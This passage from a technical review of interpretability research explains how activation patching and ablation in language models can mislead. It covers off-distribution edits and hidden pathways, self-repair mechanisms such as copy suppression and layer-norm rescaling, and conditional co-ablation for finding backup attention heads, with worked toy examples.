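An off-distribution state does not change the output if it differs from natural states only in ways that later layers ignore. Suppose activation b is 5 when activation a is high and 1 when a is low, and later layers depend only on the sign of b. A patch that sets b to 1 while a is high creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence harmless for claims about the overall computation.

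They call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in the given context but affects behaviour after an edit. The unit max(0, a − b − 1) is a simple example. In a fuller one, a state h has four entries and feeds three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

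The network answers A if the sum of the units is positive, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The researcher adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the B states to turn them into A states.

| State | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
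| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits produce the answer A, so a researcher who looks only at answers will count both as successes. But the edit to B1 works entirely through u₃, which no natural state activates.

Grant and colleagues then move the edited B1 to the nearest weighted average of the natural A states. This silences u₃ and brings the sum to 0, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. But this average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of A1 and A2, which is not a natural state either, and the network does not classify it as A. The table gives better evidence that the divergence caused the effect, because u₃ is zero for all four natural states.

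A hidden pathway can also cause a dormant change, which has no effect on behaviour in the contexts tested but alters it in others. In an extension of the same network, a context value can push the answer towards a third class, C. The answer for the edited B1 is still A when the context value is below 0.75. At 0.9 it becomes C, although no natural state leads to C at that value. A researcher would have to test every possible context to rule out such changes.

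Whether divergence does harm depends on the claim. Suppose a network decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so that they cancel. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. If a researcher patches only h₂ from the latter into the former, the result is (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, exactly the value on the source input. The experiment correctly shows that changing h₂ can reverse the decision. It would be wrong to conclude that the network normally decides by h₂, since only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation unlikely in real models.

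If a vector v is in the null space of a matrix W, adding v to W's input leaves the output unchanged but may change the individual products summed to produce it, so a claim about one of those products could be wrong. To show that a direction has no effect, a researcher has to move activations along it, even if the model would not naturally produce the resulting activations.

The size of a patch's effect is therefore a poor guide to harm. *reward-lens* labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is under a tenth of the original difference in the model's scores, and pernicious otherwise. This rule would label a dormant change harmless wherever it stays dormant, and it could label a patch pernicious simply because the patch works well through the normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues suggest a more direct check, which is to isolate the part of the edited vector that departs from nearby natural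 states, add it to many other natural states, and see whether the output ever changes. This check can also miss a dormant change if the test states don't include a context that activates it.

### Keeping edits close to natural states

One response is to penalise divergence while searching for the edit. Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to distributed alignment search. If an edit should give one variable the value u and another the value w, they average natural states that have those values, and use the average h* as a target for the edited state ĥ:

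loss = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this loss reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. Accuracy is the share of edits after which the model gave the answer the hypothesis predicted.

They also tried a version that applies the loss only to the subspaces holding the variables, using artificial data with ten classes, two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Training on behaviour alone gave a distance of 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions and an accuracy of 99.7%. Training on the new loss alone gave 0.007 and 99.88%. In a harder test, they learned the edits on one group of classes and applied them to another. Across 30 training runs, accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each increase of 0.1 in the distance. The runs used three different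 combinations of losses, so this correlation does not show that the distance caused the errors.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller distance does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways, and that the loss also penalises harmless divergence. They tested the version for single subspaces only on artificial data. The loss's target is an average, which can itself be off distribution, like the mean of A1 and A2.

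Another response is to move activations along the curve on which natural states lie. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tries this with activations that encode the mean, between 300 and 700, of a distribution of numbers. These activations form a curve, so a straight line from one group of them to another leaves it. Steering along the straight line gave predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer. *MANCE* (2026), a method for erasing concepts from activations, starts from the more general hypothesis that when two edits have the same effect on the target concept, the one that stays among natural states will do less damage to other concepts.

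### Surgical interventions

For philosophers who explain causation through manipulation, the basic idea of a fair test of whether A causes B is a "surgical" change in A, one that can affect B only through A, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Giving patients a drug is not surgical if being treated has a placebo effect, because patients may then recover even if the drug does nothing.

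An activation edit meets this standard because it overwrites the chosen numbers and nothing else, so any later change must come from those numbers. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner draw on this account of causation when they compare removing information about a property by projection to an intervention that cuts one variable off and leaves the other mechanisms intact. The comparison is weaker for concepts than for vectors, because a vector may carry more than the concept a researcher has in mind. For example, a mean-difference vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts used to compute it.

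Even when an edit changes only its target, it remains unclear how later layers will respond to an unfamiliar input. The philosopher James Woodward argued in 2000 that a generalisation can be invariant within one domain, meaning that it holds under interventions there, and still have exceptions outside it. The rule "this unit is always silent" holds for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but not for (1, −1). An edit that produces (1, −1) reveals a causal fact about the unit, but that fact does not explain any output on natural inputs.

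The experiment is meaningful even though the state is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* give the example of physicists who calculate how a system would respond to an instantaneous impulse, though presumably no real force acts that way. The unit's response to (1, −1) would be just as definite. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, in their work on causal abstraction, observe that in one sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and that not every causal explanation is apt. Millière and Buckner add that a change in behaviour should count as evidence that a network represents some feature only if departure from the training data is not enough to explain the change.

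### Choosing the set of inputs

Grant and colleagues call an edited state divergent if it lies outside the states that the data produce for the intended class. This definition depends on which data and classes are chosen. A broader definition, which calls a state natural if any input at all can produce it, still depends on what counts as an input.

When a model's inputs are token sequences, almost every edit to its internal state is off distribution, in the sense that no input produces the edited state. Token sequences can produce only countably many states in a continuous space, so a steered state almost surely isn't one of them. Mishra and colleagues prove this for idealised models with exact arithmetic. They also tested three models of roughly 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It recovered every prompt from natural activations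 but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they instead chose the token with the closest natural activation at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt. Exact reachability doesn't distinguish a tiny change from a drastic one, and they leave the question of closeness to future work.

If inputs can be any embedding vectors, nothing in the residual stream is off distribution. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, consider a block that computes

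y = x + f(LN(x))

where LN is layer normalisation and f is any continuous function. Normalised vectors have bounded length, so f(LN(x)) is bounded too. For any target y, the map from x to y − f(LN(x)) therefore sends a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of this kind leaves at least one point in place, and that point is an input that produces y. The argument extends to whole sequences and to stacks of transformer blocks. Jiang and Haghtalab note that it does not apply directly to models that receive discrete tokens.

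The same edited state can thus be impossible under one definition of an input and reachable under another. Neither definition is much use for judging an ablation, because the first makes nearly every edit off distribution and the second makes none. A useful definition needs a tolerance and a set of inputs, which should match the claim under test. For example, Wang and colleagues computed their means from three-name prompts, which produce states that are normal for English text. But those states don't encode a repeated name, so they are off distribution for a claim about IOI prompts alone.

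## Self-repair: why later components offset an ablation

Later components often make up for part of what an ablation removes, so an important component can look minor. Researchers have found this effect, called self-repair, in several families of language models, but they disagree about whether later components take over the ablated component's function or merely stop counteracting its output.

### Measuring self-repair

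Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between an ablation's total effect and its direct effect:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the component's direct effect)

The same formula works for a logit difference. Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to the logit difference, and ablating it removes that contribution. If the logit difference falls by only 0.4, self-repair is −0.4 − (−1.0) = 0.6. If it falls by 1.3, self-repair is −0.3, which means that later components contributed less without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

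The measure gives only the net response. In the toy network with components A, B and C, ablating A removed a direct contribution of 2. Under C's second rule, B then lost 1 and C gained 2, so self-repair was 1. A value of zero could mean nothing responded, or repair and breakage cancelled out.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues reported the first case of self-repair in 2022, in which backup name movers take over in the IOI circuit. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters and a design based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew lost heads. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time, substituting its outputs on 15 other prompts, and tracked the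 logit of the model's top answer.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done. They had expected at least as much damage, since the ablation might also break later layers. To see why, they compared each later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation.

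McGrath and colleagues describe the two responses with toy models they call erasure and self-repair. In both, the later component compensates completely. The table below uses a weaker version, with 70% compensation.

| Case | Removed component | Later component | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser, intact | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Eraser, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup, after ablation | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

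Whether the later component is an eraser or a backup, the removed direct effect is 1, the logit falls by 0.3, and self-repair is 0.7. If it is an eraser, 0.3 is the ablated component's net contribution to the intact network's output, after erasure. If it is a backup, the ablated component contributes the full 1 in the intact network, so the 0.3 fall understates its contribution. The self-repair score is the same in both cases, but they can be distinguished in the intact run, where an eraser's contribution is already negative.

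Across all prompts, compensation was most regular at attention layer 23 of 32, where a linear regression on the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Repair was incomplete at every layer after the 13th. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations of early layers, later attention layers compensated more, but at layer 23 almost all of the repair came from MLP layers lowering the logit less than they had before the ablation. The name "Hydra effect", which suggests other components taking over, therefore fits the most regular case poorly.

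Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to keep backups because of dropout. The experiment ruled this out as a general explanation, since DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair puzzling because it protects against a kind of damage that never occurs in use. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components and so reward robustness, but they did not test this.

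### Copy suppression

Erasure also occurs in attention heads. The most detailed account is of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue that the head does the same job on ordinary text as on IOI prompts. On the text "All's fair in love and", the head works as follows.

1. Earlier components copy from the text and predict "love" as the next word.
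2. The head's query picks up this prediction, so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. They then used each token's output direction as the query to imitate a confident prediction of that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the best-matching key belonged to the same token.

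They also removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the same token's logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on ordinary web text, measured by KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. Two results in the later version of the work, by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), make that figure less impressive. Many other late heads kept more than half of their effect under similar restrictions, and head 10.7 scored only 45% when they measured the absolute change in loss.

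Copy suppression leads to self-repair without any mechanism for detecting damage. On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", and the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, respond by lowering its logit. Ablating the name movers weakens this prediction, so the negative heads attend less to "Mary" and lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues divided the change in each later component's contribution by the sum of these changes, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

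Backup name movers also contributed, but through a different mechanism. These heads raise the logit of the name they attend to, and the name movers' output makes them attend less to "Mary". When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and raise its logit.

It remains unclear exactly what these heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the output direction for "Mary" from the changes that reached the later heads' queries. This made little difference to most backup heads, so they must depend on something else in the name movers' output. Even the negative heads responded only partly to that direction.

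The negative heads can also compensate for each other. Ablating head 10.7 leaves a copied token more strongly predicted, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. In this case, self-repair lowers the token's logit because the ablated head had been lowering it.

This kind of opposition may be useful in the intact model. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that negative heads limit the penalty for confident mistakes, though it does not show why training produced them. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression heads in larger models, but the effects were weaker in Llama 2 7B and 13B. On IOI prompts, those models showed no clear division between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it. The 39% figure may therefore not apply to larger models.

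### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and IOI sentences are narrow tests, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic edit. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They tested models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, usually on a million tokens. Each head matters for only a small share of tokens, so they compared models on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

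Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete, and averages hid large differences. For the same head, repair could be almost absent on one token and exceed the lost direct effect on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia 410M, the size of the direct effect was not clearly related to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism and follows no simple rule.

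They are fairly optimistic about finding circuits despite self-repair. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out even if repair hides much of their effect. Borderline components are more likely to end up on the wrong side of the cut-off. The argument is weaker if repair is concentrated on the most important components, which McGrath and colleagues think is likely.

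### Rescaling by layer normalisation

In Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers at each depth run side by side, so no component comes after a head in the last layer. Yet ablating such a head often costs less than its direct effect. Only the final normalisation can be responsible. If its divisor is S before the ablation and S′ afterwards, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

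If the ablation shrinks the stream, S′ is smaller than S, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5.

| S/S′ | Gain on the existing logit | Loss from the head | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1.02 | 0.20 | −0.51 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
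| 1.06 | 0.60 | −0.53 | +0.07 | 0.57 |

A 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the lost effect, because it acts on the whole logit, not just the head's share. With a 6% change, the ablation raises the correct token's logit.

To see when the stream shrinks, let h be the intact stream and w the head's output. Zeroing the head gives a squared length of

|h − w|² = |h|² − 2h·w + |w|²

The stream shrinks if h·w is greater than half of |w|², which is true when the head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is common when a head strongly supports the right token, because other components probably support that token too.

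They checked the scale for one head in Pythia 160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Ablating the head shrank the residual stream on 91% of those tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer could even raise the correct token's logit when the head had been supporting that token.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, across many layers and models. They call this figure directional rather than precise. The offset on a single token was often larger than the direct effect, so they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. They note that the average could also be 30% if normalisation more than made up for the head in 30% of cases. They sometimes describe the figure as a share of the direct effect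 and sometimes as a share of self-repair, which differ unless repair is complete.

Normalisation would rescale any vector in the same way, but its response to an off-distribution edit can look purposeful, and Rushing and Nanda had first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation scale. Freezing the scale makes the remaining effect easier to attribute to particular components, but the result is no longer the ablation's full effect on the model.

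### Anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda also examined the MLP layers that McGrath and colleagues had found to erase earlier contributions. Some individual neurons, like the eraser in the toy model of the Hydra effect, oppose an earlier component's output until that component is ablated. Rushing and Nanda call the resulting repair anti-erasure.

Researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia 160M and, for each token, identified the neuron in that layer that contributed most to self-repair. On most of the tokens they examined, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have hidden the neuron's negative contribution.

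A few neurons can account for much of the self-repair. Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens studied. It was not always the same neuron. In the Pythia 160M example, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of tokens.

Other neurons in the layer change too. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of neurons change their contributions by small amounts, many of which cancel out. The neurons that repair the most can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. Ranking neurons by how much they repaired also favours those that happened to change in the right direction on that token, so it probably exaggerates how much the repair is concentrated in a few neurons.

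Rushing and Nanda offer a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that the stream carries a running estimate of the answer, and that each layer tends to reduce the error remaining in that estimate. If one head has already corrected an error, later heads that could correct it do less. As evidence, they report that adding the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium back to its input reduced the head's direct effect, and that adding more reduced it further. They also mention evidence against the hypothesis, such as their impression that previous-token and induction heads do not benefit from self-repair.

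### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares a model with a component present and with it removed, so it can't show whether a later component responds gradually or switches on at some point in between. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu vary the amount of signal removed in steps. They argue that self-repair has a single explanation: later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and an ablation removes that opposition.

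Four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral) judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("true", "True" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's. In each model, a core of one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

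A dose λ says how much of the difference between the two statements the core still carries. If a core neuron has activation a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

For example, if a neuron is 8 on a true statement and 2 on the false partner, a(λ) is 5 + 3λ.

| Edit on the true statement | Activation | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | +1 |
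| Midpoint | 5 | 0 |
| Value from the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.67 |

Here zero ablation pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +1.67, which exaggerates the correct signal. Mean ablation can also set the activation far from the pair's midpoint. If the dataset mean is 5, the dose for a pair with activations of 9 and 7 is −3, because the two activations are close together. Resampling from a balanced set of similar statements gives doses close to either +1 or −1. With all three methods, the dose depends on the data and varies from pair to pair.

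Ahmad and colleagues then measured later "directions", meaning neurons or similar units that each write along a fixed vector. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how much of the verdict margin was lost. This loss, E, is positive if the direction supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Between doses of +1 and −1, they found that it roughly follows a straight line:

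E = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no difference between the statements, and the slope γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. For neuron 13033 in layer 27 of Qwen, a strong counterweight, own is −1.79 and γ is −1.16. The table compares this neuron's fitted line with the response of an imaginary neuron that switches abruptly.

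| Dose λ | Fitted line | Imaginary switch |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −2.95 | −2.95 |
| +½ | −2.37 | −2.95 |
| 0 | −1.79 | −1.79 |
| −½ | −1.21 | −1.79 |
| −1 | −0.63 | −1.79 |

An ablation to zero would give the same repair of 1.16 for both neurons, so only the intermediate doses distinguish them. The Qwen neuron still opposes the right answer at every dose in the table, and appears to help only because it does so less strongly.

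Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses. The base versions of the models, before instruction tuning, showed the same response.

Directions whose input weights more closely matched the core's output vector also tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well, so the relationship is not specific to the slope.

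They repeated the test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They varied the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 between their values on pairs of prompts with the two names swapped, and measured ten known heads in the next two layers. Seven heads, five of them backup name movers, responded linearly and in the direction that offset the change. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

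Two of the remaining heads, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded. The response of the last, 11.10, was curved but became nearly straight when the researchers varied head 10.7 together with the name movers. This fits the finding that the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, compensate for each other.

### Release or reaction

Every component of a transformer computes the same function before and after an ablation, so in one sense none of them reacts to damage. The important difference is whether the ablation pushes a later component outside the range it uses on ordinary inputs. A component that normally opposes the ablated one stays within that range, but a hidden pathway does not. If self-repair comes mostly from reduced opposition, the small drop in performance after an ablation is often a fair measure of the ablated component's net contribution, and its direct effect is misleading.

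Independent evidence supports opposition in intact models. Head 10.7 suppresses copied words on ordinary text, and many of the neurons that repair most contribute negatively before the ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that, even without ablation, layers correct one another several times on nearly all tokens. But these findings do not show that all self-repair works this way, and the dose experiments leave several gaps.

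The main experiments cover one kind of question and one answer position. The researchers chose directions whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. These are good candidates for influencing a true-or-false verdict, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about the model as a whole. Directions without readable labels may respond differently, and the experiments do not show what share of all repair the chosen directions provide.

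A negative slope also doesn't establish that a component opposes the right answer in the intact model, as the word "counterweight" suggests. One direction in Mistral has an own value of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it adds 0.22 to the margin in the intact model and 0.30 at a dose of zero. It counts as a counterweight even though it supports the right answer throughout. A backup that contributes nothing in the intact model and grows steadily as the core weakens would fit the same equation, with an own value equal to −γ. The linear fit can rule out an abrupt switch, but it can't always distinguish weakening opposition from growing help.

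The evidence for a straight line is limited too. Outside the range from +1 to −1, most responses level off. Inside it, the test doses lie between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues report that joining neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. They conclude only that the response is smooth and close to linear.

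The measurements are also averages over hundreds of statement pairs. Even if a neuron switched abruptly on every statement, its average response would be a straight line if the switching doses were spread evenly between +1 and −1. Rushing and Nanda found large differences between tokens for the same head, so this possibility needs a test on individual prompts.

A more basic limitation is that the dose reverses a signal without deleting the component that carries it. At a dose of zero, the core keeps everything the two prompts have in common. On IOI prompts, this could include a signal that some name mover has already copied a name. Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads may respond to signals that a task is already done. If so, swapping one name for the other would not fully activate the backup heads, but removing the name movers might. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results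 do not rule out components that play no part in the intact model and become active only under ablation.

The same limitation helps explain why they attribute so little to normalisation. They estimate that it accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in three prominent counterweights, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. That maximum comes from a dose of −7, and at −1 the largest share is 0.6%. Normalisation also can't explain why some directions switch from opposing the answer to supporting it, because it multiplies them by a positive number, which can't change their sign.

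Reversing a component may not shrink the stream the way deleting it does. Suppose the stream has a squared length of 100, the core's output w has a squared length of 4, and h·w is 5. If nothing else changes, the stream's squared length depends on the core's new output as follows.

| Core's output | Dose λ | Squared length of the stream | S/S′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | +1 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 94 | 1.03 |
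| −w | −1 | 96 | 1.02 |
| −3w | −3 | 124 | 0.90 |

Deletion shrinks the residual stream most, while a large reversed output makes it longer. In Gemma and Qwen, the stream became longer as the reversal got stronger on true statements. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters more for deletion and say their estimate does not apply to deletion.

The two estimates also measure different things. Rushing and Nanda's 30% includes rescaling's boost to the whole logit, while the 4.5% includes only its boost to one direction's contribution. In Llama, fully reversing the core raised the scale factor on true statements to 1.023. Multiplying the average intact margin of about 3.9 by this factor adds roughly 0.09, more than the 0.06 rise in the prominent counterweight's contribution. Normalisation can therefore explain almost none of a single neuron's change and still offset a noticeable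 part of the damage to the output.

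## Backup components and interactions between components

Suppose a network's output is y = max(a, b), and components a and b both output 1. Setting either to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers y to 0. Single ablations therefore give both components a score of 0, although the output depends entirely on them.

The interaction between two components is the drop in performance from removing both, minus the sum of the drops from removing each alone. Here it is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. The table compares three rules, with a and b equal to 1 in each.

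| Output | Cost of removing a | Cost of removing b | Cost of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction is positive when ablating one component makes the other matter more, as with a main component and its backup, and negative when it makes the other matter less, as with two successive steps in one pathway.

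Ablating components one at a time can't reveal a backup. A component that no later layer uses also has no effect when removed, so it gets the same score as a and b in the first row. Only ablating components together can distinguish the two cases. But the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million trios, so researchers need a way to choose which to test.

### Conditional co-ablation

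Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a set S of components that a researcher already considers important. They look for other components that become more important once S has gone. For each candidate u, they compare the network with and without u, first with S present and then with S removed:

score(u) = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S

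The effect of an ablation is the change in the logits of the whole vocabulary. Its size is the variance of those changes, weighted by the probability that the intact model gives each token and averaged over prompts. For example, suppose the intact model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, and an ablation lowers one logit by 2 and leaves the other unchanged. The average change is −1, each change differs from it by 1, and the size is 1. A shift common to all logits correctly has a size of zero, because it doesn't change the probabilities that the softmax produces.

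Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements of the intact network can't replace this comparison. In their example, q is 1 while S is present and 0 once it has gone. Two candidates, b and n, both have an activation of 1. The output is

q + (1 − q) · b

and n plays no part in it. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b does, so ablating b changes nothing. The derivative of the output with respect to b is 1 − q, which is also zero. The backup b and the irrelevant n therefore have the same activation, the same derivative and the same ablation effect, and any score based on these three facts must treat them alike. Without S, the output is simply b. Ablating b then removes the output completely, while ablating n still does nothing.

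The formula can also be written as q + b − qb, which is symmetric in q and b. Removing S alone has no effect in this example, so the main pathway is as hard to detect as its backup. A researcher using the method has to supply S, and Gong and colleagues leave finding it to others.

They also show how a candidate's effect relates to its interactions. If S contains two components, s and t, the change in u's effect when S is removed equals

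I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

The last term is the part of the three-way joint effect that the single effects and pairwise interactions don't explain. The method gives this sum without measuring each term. The terms can cancel, however, so u can have a low score even if it interacts with something in S.

### Finding the backup name movers

The IOI circuit offers a test because Wang and colleagues had already listed eight backup name movers. Gong and colleagues took the three regular name movers as S and set heads to zero. The intact model's logit difference on their prompts was 2.57.

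| Heads removed | Sum of single-head costs | Cost of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The two groups cost 0.28 and 0.30 when removed separately, so the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.58 = 0.72.

The network keeps most of its logit difference without the name movers because the direct contributions of other heads increase. In the intact network, the name movers contributed 2.52. After they were ablated, the backups' contribution rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39. The listed backups therefore supplied only about half of the heads' compensation. The rest came from a group that includes the two negative name movers, which counteract the name movers.

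Gong and colleagues then ranked all 141 remaining heads and checked how well each ranking identified the eight backups. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based importance score in the intact network | 0.665 |
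| Effect of ablating each head after the name movers have gone | 0.758 |
| Difference between the two ablation effects | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing two states of the network. Taking the same difference with the best gradient-based score gave 0.938. Even so, a researcher without Wang and colleagues' list could not have identified the eight backups from the ranking, because only four of them were among the top eight heads and about six were among the top 20.

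A researcher who knows what to look for can find evidence about backups in the intact network. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the final position to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96 for identifying backups, and ranking them by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93. The proof about b and n does not rule out such evidence, because it covers only activations, derivatives and single ablations.

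A high AUC is also less surprising because Wang and colleagues had found the backups by removing the name movers. To check for circularity, Gong and colleagues made a second list using only attention patterns, copying behaviour and direct contributions in the intact network. This list had five weakly contributing heads, three of which were also on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the second list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

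To test whether removing any three important heads would give the same ranking, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, change in output and depth. Removing these trios gave an average AUC of only 0.40 on new prompts, so the backups' growing importance is specific to the loss of the name movers. Rescaling does not explain this growth, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when they froze the normalisation scale.

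They next tested whether adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation completes the circuit. They kept only the circuit's heads, set all others to their means, and measured how far the logit difference fell when they also removed the name movers. Incompleteness is the gap between this fall and the fall in the full network. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.30 with the documented backups, 0.24 with the top eight heads, and 0.50 with eight random heads. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the ablation gave the smallest gap, 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup, so a small gap can come from heads that are not documented backups.

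Evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 12 further tests, Gong and colleagues ablated a group of heads and then froze each remaining head at its intact output, to see how much repair it had provided. The score correlated positively with this repair in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. They also looked for backups to induction heads in eight other models. Removing the heads that the score selected always did more damage than removing random ones. In three of those models, however, removing the heads selected by ordinary single-head ablation did even more damage.

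### Noising, denoising and the interaction term

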